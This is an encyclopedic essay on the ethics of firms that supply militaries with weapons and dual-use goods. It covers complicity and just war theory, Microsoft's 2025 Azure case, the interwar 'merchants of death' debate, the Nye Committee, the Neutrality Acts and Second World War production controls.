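# Dual-Use Technology and the Ethics of Supplying Militaries

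## Dual-use technology and the moral question about its suppliers

Dual-use technology means goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Armed forces buy much of it from private firms, along with weapons that have no civilian use. Ethicists and lawyers have long debated what those firms owe to the people their products may protect or harm, and opinion has shifted back and forth with events since the nineteenth century.

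An army might buy artillery shells from a munitions company, diesel engines for its trucks from an engine maker, and file storage from a cloud-computing company, which rents out storage and processing in its own data centres. The shells' only function is to kill people and destroy things. The engines are components that would work just as well in delivery lorries, and their military use depends on whether the trucks carry ammunition, food or wounded soldiers. The cloud service is general-purpose. Its servers can hold a hospital's records, an army's payroll or an army's target lists, and the company that owns them may not know which.

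All three firms are suppliers, meaning private firms that provide a military with weapons, components, software or services. Most people would judge them differently, but the type of product does not determine how. Components vary especially widely, from fuzes, which fit only munitions, to microchips, which may end up in washing machines or missiles. Trucks are not weapons, but an army needs them to get its shells to the guns.

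### An item, a purpose or a buyer

After the Second World War, "dual-use" referred to nuclear materials that could be used for either energy production or weapons, according to the University of Oxford's *Weapons or wonders*. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* summarises the broader meaning now used in European Union law, which covers any item, including software and technology, that has both civil and military uses. The engine and the cloud service therefore qualify, but the shell does not, because goods designed or modified for military use belong on separate military lists, according to a note to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020).

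Under the same EU rules, the need for an export licence can also depend on a product's intended use and its buyer. Dual-use goods that appear on no control list still need a licence if they are intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter can therefore sell an unlisted truck engine to a foreign haulage firm without a licence, but needs one to sell the same engine to the army of an embargoed country.

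John Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, argued that no classification could be permanent or universal, because an item's status depends on who is in a position to misuse it. By his account, scissors are dual-use between the airport security gate and the baggage-claim exit, but not elsewhere. Ammonium nitrate is an ordinary fertiliser, yet Australia and Saudi Arabia already regulated its supply because bomb-makers use it. Forge proposed that an item whose primary purpose is not weapons is dual-use if there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will put it into an improvised one.

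That definition includes a moral judgment. Forge counts every new weapon as a bad use, even one that a friendly state develops for national defence, and acknowledges assuming this without argument. Someone who thinks a decent country needs an army will not see selling engines to that army as misuse. EU law's wording, which refers to civil and military uses, leaves open whether military use is bad, so it is the better starting point for debating the ethics of supplying armies.

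*The Limits of Dual Use*, an article about neuroscience research, argues that the boundary between civilian and military domains is now too blurred for the term "dual use" to be much help, and that regulators should look for specific harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and military affairs. A cloud service that stores intercepted telephone calls for an intelligence unit fits that description better than it fits either "civil" or "military".

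### What changes a supplier's position

It matters how specific a product is to violence, because a company that makes purely destructive goods cannot claim that its customer wants them for a peaceful purpose. Customising ordinary goods can have a similar effect. The International Commission of Jurists' *Corporate Complicity & Legal Accountability* (2008), written by a panel of eight legal experts, separates tailor-made products from generic ones. A computer company that adapts its software so that a government can track a minority has to learn the purpose in order to do the work. When the goods are generic, courts may hesitate to hold the seller responsible because misuse was beyond its control. The panel thought courts should hesitate much less when there is evidence that the seller knew how the goods were likely to be used. Even goods made only for violence can be used legitimately, as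 when an army fires shells at an invading column.

A partly separate question is how much the supplier can foresee about downstream use, meaning what the buyer, or someone the buyer passes the product to, does with it. The shell maker knows that the shells will explode but perhaps not where or in which war, and the engine maker knows less. The panel's list of signs that a supplier knew or should have known includes warnings from outside groups, published reports on the buyer's conduct, orders of a strange size and a long business relationship. The panel also advises against deliberate ignorance, which it says raises a company's legal risk. This is the reason for due diligence, in which a supplier checks who will use its product, for what, and with what likely harm.

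Suppliers also differ in how much control they keep after a sale. A manufacturer cannot recall a shell it has sold, while an engine maker keeps a little leverage through spare parts and servicing. A cloud company supplies its product every day and can stop, so continuing to supply it is also a decision.

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military in 2025 show how far that control extends. In August, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing large quantities of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain storage and AI services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's standard terms of service already included a use restriction (a contract term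 or company policy that forbids named uses of a product) against mass surveillance. But the company did not read its customers' content, even during the review. It relied on its own business records, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not access.

Microsoft therefore had the power to switch the service off but no clear view of how the customer was using it. It also acted late. According to the Guardian text reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Smith's message, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Other critics thought the step was too narrow. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid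 Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) published a letter in which several rights groups called on the company to suspend all business that was contributing to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies, a request that a shell maker would not have faced about goods it had already delivered.

### Just war theory

Whether a supplier has helped with something wrong depends on what makes the use of force wrong. Just war theory covers when war may be fought and how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, by Seth Lazar, places it between realism, which in one version denies that morality applies once fighting starts, and pacifism, which holds that nothing could justify the horrors of war. Under just war theory, a state needs a just cause, which can be either defending itself or an ally, or intervening to stop the gravest atrocities. The war must also be proportionate, so that the good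 it achieves outweighs the harm it causes. Philosophers differ over how strict these conditions are. *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), by Thomas Hurka, presents just cause as a limit that good results cannot override, so a war can be wrong even if it has the best overall outcome. Lazar's entry presents a war without a just cause as very hard to justify, though not impossible in principle.

Other rules govern conduct once the war has begun. Discrimination requires fighters to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to aim only at military objectives. Proportionality applies here too, and forbids attacks whose foreseen but unintended civilian deaths would be excessive relative to the military gain. On the traditional view, a soldier who follows these rules fights permissibly whatever the war is about. Revisionist philosophers reply that success in an unjust war is not a gain, so there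 is nothing to weigh the civilian deaths against. If the traditional view extends to suppliers, a firm might reasonably ask only whether its customer obeys the rules of conduct, but if the revisionists are right, it also has to judge whether the war is just.

### Complicity

The legal scholar James G. Stewart writes in *Complicity* that "complicity is responsibility for helping". More exactly, it is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. A firm that arms a just defence fought within the rules is therefore not complicit, because there is no wrong to contribute to. The philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, distinguishes complicity, which requires the accomplice to have done something, from vicarious responsibility, which people bear merely because of a relationship, as a commander may for subordinates. The usual elements of complicity are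 contribution, knowledge and intention.

A company can contribute to an abuse that could have happened without it. The International Commission of Jurists' panel recognises three kinds of contribution. A company may enable an abuse that could not otherwise have happened, as when troops can reach a remote village only from the company's airstrip. It may exacerbate an abuse by increasing the number of victims or the severity of the harm, as electric batons can when supplied to police who already torture. Or it may facilitate an abuse, for instance with software that lets a government pursue dissidents more efficiently.

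It is harder to judge how large a contribution is. Just war theorists have argued about this intensely because so many civilians work in support of wars. One estimate cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts them at up to a quarter of the population in modern industrialised countries. International law protects these civilians from deliberate attack. Bazargan (2017) notes in *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering* that the protection covers even scientists and engineers whose work substantially advances the fighting. Revisionists doubt that people who knowingly make a substantial contribution to an unjust war are morally entitled to the same protection. Others answer that civilians' contributions are usually too small or too remote for them to lose it.

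That answer needs a way of measuring contributions, and Beebee and Kaiserman (2020) offer one in *Causal Contribution in War*. When several events cause an outcome together, they define each event's contribution as the probability of the outcome given that event and the background circumstances, divided by the sum of those probabilities for all the events. Their example is a car crash caused by a very drunk driver and a mild rainstorm. If the crash had a probability of 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.82, and the rain about 0.18. If the storm had been violent and the driver only slightly drunk, the storm would have contributed more than the drunkenness.

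The measure depends heavily on circumstances, including in war work. Driving munitions to the front can contribute a great deal to one threat and very little to another, and so can tightening the screws on a tank engine. Beebee and Kaiserman conclude that degrees of contribution provide no neat moral lines between kinds of people or kinds of activity. They are writing about who may be attacked, a much graver matter than who deserves blame for a sale, but the point also applies to firms. An engine maker may contribute more than a shell maker if the army has plenty of shells but its trucks have broken down.

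Bazargan-Forward describes three positions in Anglo-American criminal law on what a helper must know or intend to be complicit in a crime. The first, which goes back to a 1938 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand, requires that the helper act with the purpose that the crime succeed. The second requires only that the helper know the help will enable the crime. Under the third, which is more flexible, the required state of mind varies with the crime.

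An arms company normally wants to be paid and does not want any particular person to die, so if complicity requires a shared purpose, almost no such company is complicit. But if knowledge is enough, a company that keeps selling after credible reports of massacres runs a serious risk of being found complicit. The International Commission of Jurists' panel took the second view, holding that it is mostly irrelevant in law whether a company wanted to contribute to abuses. Civil law can go further and hold a company liable for harm it should have foreseen, even if it did not.

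Moral judgement allows for degrees of responsibility, not only a verdict of liable or not liable. The panel reports that South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission assigned the heaviest responsibility to businesses that helped to design apartheid, such as the mining industry. It assigned less to businesses that knew the state would use their products for repression, including arms makers, and the least to firms that had merely done ordinary business in a society built on racial rule. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin have since graded complicity by, among other things, how close and how reversible the contribution was.

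### Two claims about suppliers

Defenders of military suppliers argue that arming a legitimate state protects people. This argument has a philosophical root in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it. For Walzer, rights to life and liberty count for little unless people have a secure territory in which to exercise them, and a state's borders provide that security. He holds that states also protect the common life their citizens have built over generations. If he is right, someone has to equip the people who guard the borders, and a firm that does so helps provide that protection.

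The opposing claim is that suppliers are responsible for foreseeable harm, even when a government ordered the weapons and its soldiers fired them. *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector*, by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, applies the UN's general principles for business to arms companies. *Business & Human Rights in the Arms Trade*, a draft paper from 2026, extends the responsibility well beyond shell manufacturers to companies that make aircraft and semiconductors, run software and cloud services for militaries, or build AI systems that may inform decisions about targets. Both claims can be true, because a government can use the same shipment of shells to hold off an invasion and to bombard a town.

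## The private arms maker before 1939: from neutral merchant to "merchant of death"

The large European arms companies of the nineteenth century sold to any government that could pay. Krupp in Germany, Armstrong and Vickers in Britain and Schneider in France treated this as ordinary trade, and most of their contemporaries agreed. H. G. Wells wrote in *The Shape of Things to Come*, a 1933 novel in the form of a history book, that the practice had seemed "the most natural thing in the world" to people of that period.

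Krupp had supplied fifty-two countries by 1914, according to *Arms and the Men*, a long March 1934 article in the American business magazine *Fortune*. Alfred Krupp, who built up the firm, was keen to equip the armies of the French emperor Napoleon III, whom Prussian gunners defeated with Krupp cannon in 1870. Vickers had a similar record. Its guns were fired at British troops by the Boers in the Boer War, and in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 it sold at least as much to Russia as to Japan, Britain's ally.

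International law allowed a private firm to arm both sides in a war while its own government remained neutral. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a neutral government could not itself supply arms to a country at war, but it did not have to stop private firms from doing so. If it restricted them, it had to apply the restrictions equally to both sides.

The neutral-merchant defence was that a seller takes no side and that whoever uses a weapon answers for its use. William Armstrong, the engineer who founded the Tyneside firm, held that engineers supplied the means and that users were responsible for applying them legitimately. George Bernard Shaw gave the defence to Andrew Undershaft, the millionaire arms maker in his 1905 play *Major Barbara*. Undershaft's creed is to sell to anyone who offers an honest price, "without respect of persons or principles". He will take an order from a good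 man as cheerfully as from a bad one, and if good people would rather preach than buy weapons and fight, he does not see why they should blame him.

Undershaft also tells his son, who hopes to go into politics, that arms makers are the real government of the country: "you will make war when it suits us". The two claims conflict, because a trader can try to pass responsibility to the buyer only if he fills orders and does not decide when there will be a war. Much of the argument over the next thirty years was about which description fit the real firms.

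Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, had a more hopeful defence. The Austrian peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner recalled that he told her in the 1890s that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses. He thought that civilised nations would recoil and disband their troops once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second. The First World War did not fully test his prediction, because no army in 1914 had a weapon that fast. But governments kept fighting for four years while their weapons killed millions.

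Critics were attacking the arms makers' influence before that war began. According to the Press Association's *War Scares*, Francis Hirst, the editor of the *Economist*, told a peace conference in Washington in December 1910 that armament contractors were largely behind war scares. Britain had just been through one, in which H. H. Mulliner, a director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, spread a story that Germany was about to overtake Britain in building warships. The story reached the newspapers, Parliament paid for four new ships, and Germany increased its own spending. Mulliner later described his part in letters to *The Times* and said he had acted out of patriotism. Naval officers had also pressed for the ships.

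### The League's six objections

After the war, governments took up the criticism. In Article 8 of the Covenant of the League of Nations (1919), the member states agreed that the private manufacture of munitions was "open to grave objections", and they asked the League's Council to advise on how to prevent its "evil effects". They also told the Council to consider the needs of members that could not make the munitions necessary for their safety. These countries had to buy arms abroad, and if private firms could not sell to them, their defence would depend on the goodwill of foreign governments.

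In 1921 a League body called the Temporary Mixed Commission set out the objections in six points. Lord Marley, a Labour peer, summarised them for the House of Lords in December 1932, according to Hansard (1932), the official record of Parliament. The charges were that armament firms had:

1. fomented war scares and persuaded their own countries to adopt warlike policies;
2. tried to bribe government officials at home and abroad;
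3. spread false reports of other countries' military and naval programmes to stimulate spending;
4. influenced public opinion by controlling newspapers;
5. organised international armament rings;
6. organised international trusts that raised the prices governments paid.

Marley introduced these six points as the Commission's own reasons for acting, and a widely circulated pamphlet, *The Secret International*, printed them as its conclusions. Both were mistaken, because the points were allegations on which the Commission had not ruled. The Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, told the Commons in April 1934 that the Commission had listed considerations for and against private manufacture and then said it could not reach a final conclusion (Hansard, 1934). Simon was not disinterested, because Fortune named him among the recent shareholders of Vickers or its allied companies, though he had sold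 his shares in 1933. But he was quoting the Commission's own words, and a Foreign Office minister had described the report in much the same way eight years earlier (Hansard, 1926).

In a later report, preserved in the India Office's *File 1355/1917 Pt 5 'Arms Traffic Convention'*, most of the Commission's members set aside the question of a ban and wanted each government to regulate its own manufacturers on common principles. They hoped this would stop unauthorised manufacture and corrupt dealing. In 1922 the League's military advisers had described war material as "material exclusively designed for war", but could not draw up a complete list of it. They listed weapons and ammunition instead, which left out the lorries, metals and chemicals that an army also needs.

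By the Disarmament Conference of 1932, France, Spain, Poland and Denmark all favoured abolishing private arms manufacture. The British delegate opposed them and suggested that other countries copy Britain's existing controls. Marley told the Lords that those controls still allowed British firms to supply both China and Japan after Japan had seized Manchuria. In October 1932 China bought 1.5 million cartridges from British firms, and Japan bought 200 machine guns. In November Japan received 250,000 machine-gun cartridges and China received 40,000.

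### The case of 1934

Two American publications took the charges to a mass readership in 1934. One was the Fortune article, which *Reader's Digest* reprinted, and the other was a bestselling book by the historian Helmuth Engelbrecht and the journalist Frank Hanighen. Neither quite accused arms makers of plotting wars, though people remember both as doing so.

Fortune began with an estimate that killing a soldier in the World War had cost about $25,000, much of it profit for the arms maker. It then denied that Europe had an "Armament Ring" in the strict sense. No group of men sat around a table planning the next war, it wrote, and readers would find "neither a Machiavelli nor a Dr. Fu Manchu". Fortune worried instead about a web of mines, steelworks, banks and holding companies, owned by a handful of people, that made money when nations distrusted one another.

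Their best argument was that one arms sale could help a rival make another, whereas in most trades a rival's sale is a sale lost. A French salesman who sells 100,000 rifles to Yugoslavia, they wrote, has made it easier for a British salesman to sell 200,000 to Italy. Political scientists now call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which arms acquired for defence can make other states feel threatened and arm in turn. An arms maker could profit from it without conspiring with anyone. According to Time's *International Munitions Men*, Sir Basil Zaharoff, the most famous Vickers salesman, used it as a sales method, selling Greece its first submarine and then persuading Turkey to buy two.

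Some of Fortune's other stories were weaker. It repeated a claim that Skoda, a Czechoslovak arms company under French control, had helped to pay for Hitler's rise. Fortune admitted that it lacked documentary proof and relied largely on Hitler's failure to deny the story directly when challenged in court. It was more confident about Briey, an iron-mining district in Lorraine that the Germans held during the war and that helped to supply most of their ore. French guns had largely spared Briey, and Fortune took this as proof that the steel owners on both sides were protecting their property. Yet Fortune also reported French headquarters' explanation that if it shelled Briey, the Germans would shell the French mines at Dombasle. That military reason for restraint would have applied whoever owned the mines. A former artillery officer testified that orders forbade the bombardment, but his testimony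 does not show why commanders gave them.

The evidence on wartime trade was better, and much of it concerned dual-use goods. Fortune cited Rear Admiral Montagu Consett, the British naval attaché in Scandinavia for much of the war, who reported that Britain exported twice as much nickel to Sweden in 1915 as in the two previous years combined. Of 504 tons that Sweden imported, 70 went on to Germany. Consett argued that the rest also served German needs, because Swedish factories used it to make munitions. The exporters may have sold only metal, and only to a neutral country, but Germany badly needed that metal.

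Engelbrecht and Hanighen wrote more harshly about the arms maker, calling him "one of the most dangerous factors in world affairs" in a passage quoted by Phenomenal World (2026). But in *The Merchants of Death* (1934), they wrote that "the arms industry did not create the war system" and that the war system had created the industry. They pointed out that every constitution gives the power to make war to the government or to the people's representatives, and they traced the trouble to nationalism, militarism and the civilisation that produced them. They therefore thought nationalisation or international control of the industry was almost certain to fail if tried alone, as they wrote in a passage that the Waipa Post, a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted as *The Way Out* (1934).

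Later summaries tend to leave this out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from the Interwar Neutrality Debate* describes the book as an argument that arms manufacturers and bankers manipulated the United States into the First World War to protect their profits. That was not the authors' general explanation of war, whatever they thought about 1917. Tooley (2005), in *Merchants of Death Revisited*, credits the stark title with some of the book's fame and notes that people can easily discuss its theme without having read it.

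A reviewer in The Spectator (1934) thought the book valuable but found in it "the material for an argument" more than an argument. The same criticism is fair of most of that year's literature, which documents many cases of salesmen bribing ministers or arming both sides but does not show how many wars would have been avoided or shortened without these practices.

### What the Nye Committee found

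The United States Senate set up a special committee on the munitions industry in April 1934, amid widespread reports that arms makers had pushed the country into the First World War in 1917. Its chairman, Gerald Nye, was a North Dakota Republican who opposed American involvement in foreign wars. He promised that the investigation would show war to be "a matter of profit for the few". Over eighteen months the committee held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and Pierre du Pont of the chemical and explosives company, according to the United States Senate's *Merchants of Death*.

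The chairman announced his verdict in advance, which is a reason for caution. But the committee had letters and telegrams from the companies' own files, which most earlier critics had lacked, and all seven members, from both parties, agreed to the findings.

The first finding in the Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) was an early statement of the dual-use problem. The senators wrote that "almost none of the munitions companies" in the United States made only military goods. Westinghouse, General Electric and General Motors were among the largest suppliers to the army and navy but mainly made civilian goods, while the aircraft companies and the gunmaker Colt sold mostly to the armed forces. In a war, firms that had never made munitions would have to start. The senators also found that no country had effective control over its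 commercial chemical industry, which could make explosives and poison gas. A law against munitions makers would therefore either cover much of American industry or miss many of the most important suppliers.

The evidence was strongest on bribery. The committee found that almost all the American companies it investigated had at times used favours and commissions that amounted to bribing foreign officials or their friends. It added that agents in the field had done this, often to match foreign competitors, and that some company heads apparently did not know it was still going on. British firms were also implicated. Sir Charles Craven of Vickers-Armstrongs had advised Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, on its dealings with Chile, writing that "something is always needed to grease the ways". Clement Attlee, then deputy leader of the Labour Party, read the letter to the Commons in a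 debate recorded in Hansard as *Private Manufacture of and Trade in Arms*.

The committee found several clear cases of companies or their agents promoting war scares and false reports. While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of a Maine shipyard asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a story about a Japanese threat, although the newspaper that first ran it had thoroughly discredited its source. A du Pont agent, writing under a false name, had helped plant stories that France and Britain were building huge poison-gas factories. During a border conflict between Colombia and Peru, munitions companies told each government what the other planned to buy. These cases also support part of the charge about newspapers, although planting a story is much less than controlling a press. There was better evidence of control in France, where Fortune had traced several newspapers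 to the steel magnate François de Wendel.

The senators found a network of agreements in which American companies licensed foreign partners to make and sell their products in particular parts of the world, usually with some form of price-fixing and occasionally with shared profits. They wrote that these agreements in effect divided the world among the companies, though they found no single world ring. A company forbidden to ship goods to a country could also get around the embargo by licensing a factory there to make them. German submarines that sank American ships during the First World War used Electric Boat's patents.

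There was also direct evidence of embargo-breaking. American and European companies had evaded an embargo on arms for China, and sometimes considered routes through Europe and Panama. A grand jury indicted two Curtiss aircraft companies for breaking the 1934 embargo on Bolivia and Paraguay, which were fighting the Chaco War. Du Pont had known since 1924 that German companies were making and exporting military powder in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, but had not told the State Department. Du Pont officials said the violation went unchallenged because the British and German chemical industries had close commercial relations.

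The companies lobbied hard against disarmament. The senators found no record of any munitions company helping a proposal to limit arms, and plenty of opposition to such proposals. In the best-known case, American shipbuilders paid William Shearer to attend the 1927 naval conference in Geneva. Three shipyards held cruiser orders worth nearly $54 million that a treaty would have cut. The conference failed, and Lord Marley told the Lords that Shearer had largely succeeded in making it fail. But much of the credit came from Shearer himself, who had received $51,000 and was suing the shipbuilders for some $200,000 more, so he had a strong reason to exaggerate. The record proves that the companies wanted the talks to fail and paid someone to work against them, but not that his work caused the failure.

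The gravest charge was that arms makers started wars. The committee's evidence came mostly from South America, where Vickers had sold Chile a battle fleet after the First World War, alarming Peru, Brazil and Argentina. Vickers and Electric Boat, which had agreed to divide the world between them, both profited from the tension. Vickers took the lead in Chile and Argentina, and Electric Boat in Peru and Brazil. When the State Department helped Peru and Chile to resume diplomatic relations, Electric Boat's vice president complained to Vickers-Armstrongs about the department's "pernicious activities". The senators acknowledged that their evidence did not show that wars had started "solely because of the activities of munitions makers". But they added that wars rarely have a single cause, and that selfish interests should not be free to frighten nations into arming. According to the Senate's historians,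 the committee found little hard evidence of an active conspiracy.

The inquiry also reflected badly on the government. The War Department encouraged companies to sell modern weapons abroad so that they would still be in business if the United States needed them in another war. It considered this more important than keeping the designs secret, so other countries got the latest American military improvements. The Navy, Commerce and even State Departments helped with foreign sales. The senators called such close ties between suppliers and the armed services an "unhealthy alliance", twenty-five years before President Eisenhower warned of a "military-industrial complex".

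The inquiry ended early in 1936, after Nye suggested that Woodrow Wilson had withheld essential information from Congress before it declared war in 1917. Democratic leaders were furious, and the Senate cut off the inquiry's funding.

### Nationalise or license

Britain held its own inquiry in 1935 and 1936. The Royal Commission on the Private Manufacture of and Trading in Arms, chaired by a retired judge, Sir John Bankes, had to advise whether to leave the industry alone, control it more tightly or nationalise it. The public stayed away from the first hearing, according to *Arms Industry*, a New Zealand newspaper report. Time's *Munitions Among Gentlemen* contrasted the "decorum and courtesy" in London with the rough questioning at Nye's hearings in Washington.

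Viscount Cecil, a Conservative former minister who spoke for the League of Nations Union, told the commissioners that the industry was "as repulsive as the slave trade". Other critical witnesses included David Lloyd George, who had created the wartime Ministry of Munitions, and his successor there, Christopher Addison. According to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014), the critics generally argued that private firms were likely to create war scares to sell more arms, and some added that private manufacture was less reliable than a state monopoly.

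The argument about reliability drew on experience from the First World War. Attlee had told the Commons in 1934 that relying on private firms had failed badly, and that the price of shells fell by £400,000 a week once a national body took over the work. He wanted a core of state factories, with ordinary engineering firms ready to convert to munitions in an emergency.

Opponents of nationalization had a serious reply about capacity. A country needs far more arms in war than in peace, and someone has to pay for the spare factories. The Spectator (1934), though firmly against private manufacture, conceded that governments saved a great deal of money if private capital kept the plant ready. Fortune explained that firms could afford to do this because export orders kept their machines running between wars. A state that took over the industry and gave up exports would have to disarm, import its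 weapons or maintain a vast, mostly idle arsenal. If it kept exporting, it would have the same interest in foreign orders as the firms it had replaced.

Defining munitions was again a problem. In an earlier Commons debate, opponents of a ban on private manufacture had suggested that nearly everything counted, including boots, cloth and motor cars, so a ban would mean nationalising much of the economy. Fortune had reached a similar conclusion about steel and chemicals. Attlee answered that Parliament could ban much of the trade without banning all of it, since many goods were plainly military. That was true of shells and machine guns, but it left dual-use suppliers outside the ban, including, by the Nye Committee's account, some of the biggest.

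In a unanimous report published in October 1936, Bankes and his colleagues rejected a state monopoly. They recommended that the government take closer control of the industry but leave production partly in private hands and require licences for exports. This was defensible on the evidence. Nationalisation would have removed shareholders' interest in selling arms, but the Nye letters had shown military officials promoting exports for their own reasons. Licensing at least made a minister answerable for each sale, though a licensed sale could still be a bad one, as the British shipments to China and Japan had shown.

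### Does the moral case need a conspiracy?

The inquiries proved bribery, price-fixing, embargo-breaking, some deliberate alarmism and organised opposition to disarmament, but not that arms makers had secretly arranged a war. The moral case against the trade fails if it depends on such a plot, but most of the serious critics did not rely on one.

Cecil and Attlee sometimes argued as though the arms trade were wrong however its members behaved. Attlee called it "a trade in murder" and compared it with selling opium. But the arms trade differs from slavery, because a country can justly use a rifle to resist an invasion and nobody can justly own a slave. Attlee also wanted the state to go on producing the arms it needed, and if the arms trade were like slavery, his state factories would be as wrong as Vickers. His argument about private profit was better.

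That argument holds even if there was no plot and there were no villains. Attlee said that arms makers were not "extra wicked people", and Fortune's writers imagined the French magnates as lovable old gentlemen who wept at Chopin. Their point was about incentives. A salesman for Federal Laboratories, which sold tear gas, complained that people in his trade had "to wish for trouble to make a living". A person whose income depends on trouble may come to encourage it. Defenders could reply that most buyers' fears predated any salesman's visit. Peru and Chile, for example, had been quarrelling over the provinces of Tacna and Arica for some forty years before Electric Boat sold Peru submarines. This is a good reply to the claim that salesmen invented the conflicts, but it does not excuse making them worse.

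A supplier can be complicit in a war without conspiring to cause it. If knowledge is enough for complicity, the supplier need not even want the war. Henry Carse, the president of Electric Boat, wrote that the arms Peru wanted to buy would not ensure victory and would tend "to bring conflict to a point", but his company sold them anyway. The sale contributed to the danger of war, though Peru and Chile eventually settled their dispute peacefully. Carse could not have known they would when he made the sale.

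In just war theory, at most one side in a war can have a just cause, so a firm that arms both sides is certain to be helping at least one army that should not be fighting. It cannot defend itself by saying that its customers' cause is just. It would have to claim the moral licence that the traditional view gives to soldiers on either side, although a company, unlike a soldier, is neither under orders nor at risk.

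The arms makers more often used a simpler excuse, that if they did not meet the demand for arms, someone else would. Fortune predicted that the French magnates would give this answer if an angel questioned them about their ethics. Philosophers now discuss this justification as the inconsequence argument. Attlee called the position "profoundly immoral". He said that nobody would accept it from a heroin dealer, and that Britain had not waited for other countries to agree before it condemned the slave trade. His examples show that the excuse cannot justify every trade, but they do not settle whether it has some weight when the product, unlike heroin or slaves, may be needed for defence.

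### The Neutrality Acts

Congress turned the criticism into law before the Nye Committee had finished. The Neutrality Act of August 1935 banned exports of arms, ammunition and implements of war to every country at war, and set up a board to license arms exports in general. In 1936 Congress banned loans to countries at war, and in 1937 it extended the rules to civil wars. The State Department had wanted the president to be able to choose which side to embargo. Congress refused, and Franklin Roosevelt signed the 1935 act reluctantly.

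The obvious gap in the American arms embargoes was dual-use goods. In 1936 Congress defeated an amendment that would have barred above-normal exports of oil, copper, steel and similar materials to countries at war. The Nye Committee's report noted that considerable quantities were already going to Italy, which was then conquering Ethiopia. During the Spanish Civil War, American law barred shipments of shells to Spain but allowed the trucks that could carry them, and Texaco, Ford, General Motors and other American companies sold oil and trucks on credit to General Franco's Nationalists.

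The acts' reputation has suffered because they treated aggressors and victims alike. An equal embargo has unequal effects when only one side can make its own weapons. Italy had an arms industry and Ethiopia did not, so the loss of American supplies mattered more to Ethiopia. When Japan invaded China in 1937, Roosevelt left the acts unused because China depended on imported arms. He could do this because neither country had formally declared war. The embargo shared a weakness with the neutral merchant's defence, since neither took account of which side was in the right. The drafters of Article 8 had seen part of the difficulty in 1919, when they told the League's Council to remember countries that could not arm themselves.

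It is less certain how much the acts helped Nazi Germany. They applied only to countries at war, so Britain and France could buy American arms until they declared war in September 1939, after which the embargo blocked new purchases for about two months. Critics argue more convincingly that the acts gave aggressors reason to expect little American resistance, though it is hard to measure how much this influenced anyone's decisions. Harry Truman later called the Nye inquiry "pure demagoguery" and blamed it for turning opinion against the arms industry and leaving the United States less prepared for the Second World War.

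In November 1939 Congress allowed countries at war to buy American arms if they paid in cash and carried the goods in their own ships. The terms were the same for everyone, but Britain and France controlled the sea routes, so the change helped them and not Germany. Nye had wanted a broader embargo.

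## War production, the trials of industrialists and Eisenhower's warning, 1939 to 1961

The war in Europe weakened the case for treating all buyers of arms alike. In the 1939 debate over the American arms embargo, Senator George Norris of Nebraska, who had voted against entering the First World War, said that absolute neutrality was impossible because lifting the embargo would help Britain and France and keeping it would help Hitler. Germany's invasion of Poland had changed other minds in Congress, and in November the House approved "cash and carry" by 243 votes to 181.

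Cash and carry depended on buyers having cash, and by the end of 1940 Britain was running short of dollars. On 29 December President Roosevelt told radio listeners that the United States must be "the great arsenal of democracy". The Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 then allowed the government to buy arms and lend or give them to any country whose defence the president considered vital to American security. Manufacturers no longer had to defend their sales by claiming neutrality, because an elected government had chosen which side to supply. Some of the recipients were not democracies, including, from late 1941, Stalin's Soviet Union, which had joined Germany in dividing Poland two years earlier.

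### Profits under state control

In January 1942, a month after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt set up the War Production Board to direct industry. The board soon stopped civilian car production, and the car companies made tanks, aircraft engines and bombers instead, much as the Nye Committee had predicted.

Congress remembered the charge that arms makers had grown rich from the last war. It banned contracts that paid a company its costs plus a percentage of them, because they rewarded companies for letting costs rise. The Renegotiation Act of 1942 allowed the government to reopen contracts and recover excessive profits, and the tax on excess profits eventually reached 95 per cent. Price controls held down the cost of many materials. The government also paid for many of the new factories and leased them to private companies. This arrangement was somewhere between the nationalisation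 Attlee had wanted and the private industry his opponents had defended.

These measures partly answered the charge of profiteering, since a company that must hand back most of its windfall has less to gain from a war. But Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had written in his diary in 1940 that a capitalist country preparing for war must let business make money from it, or business would not work. Business did make money, and about two-thirds of the value of the main military contracts went to a hundred companies, which came out of the war larger and closer to the armed services.

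Complaints about suppliers also changed during the war, when some were accused of harming their own side. In 1942 a Justice Department official told Senator Harry Truman's committee on war contracts that Standard Oil of New Jersey's pre-war agreements with the German chemical combine IG Farben had held back American production of synthetic rubber. The company denied it. In 1943 the committee reported that a Curtiss-Wright plant in Ohio had passed off defective aircraft engines as sound. Arthur Miller's play *All My Sons* (1947) is about a manufacturer who ships cracked cylinder heads to the air force and lets his partner take the blame. Unlike Shaw's arms maker, who boasted of selling to anyone, he is condemned for killing his own side's pilots, though not for making engine parts for a war against Hitler.

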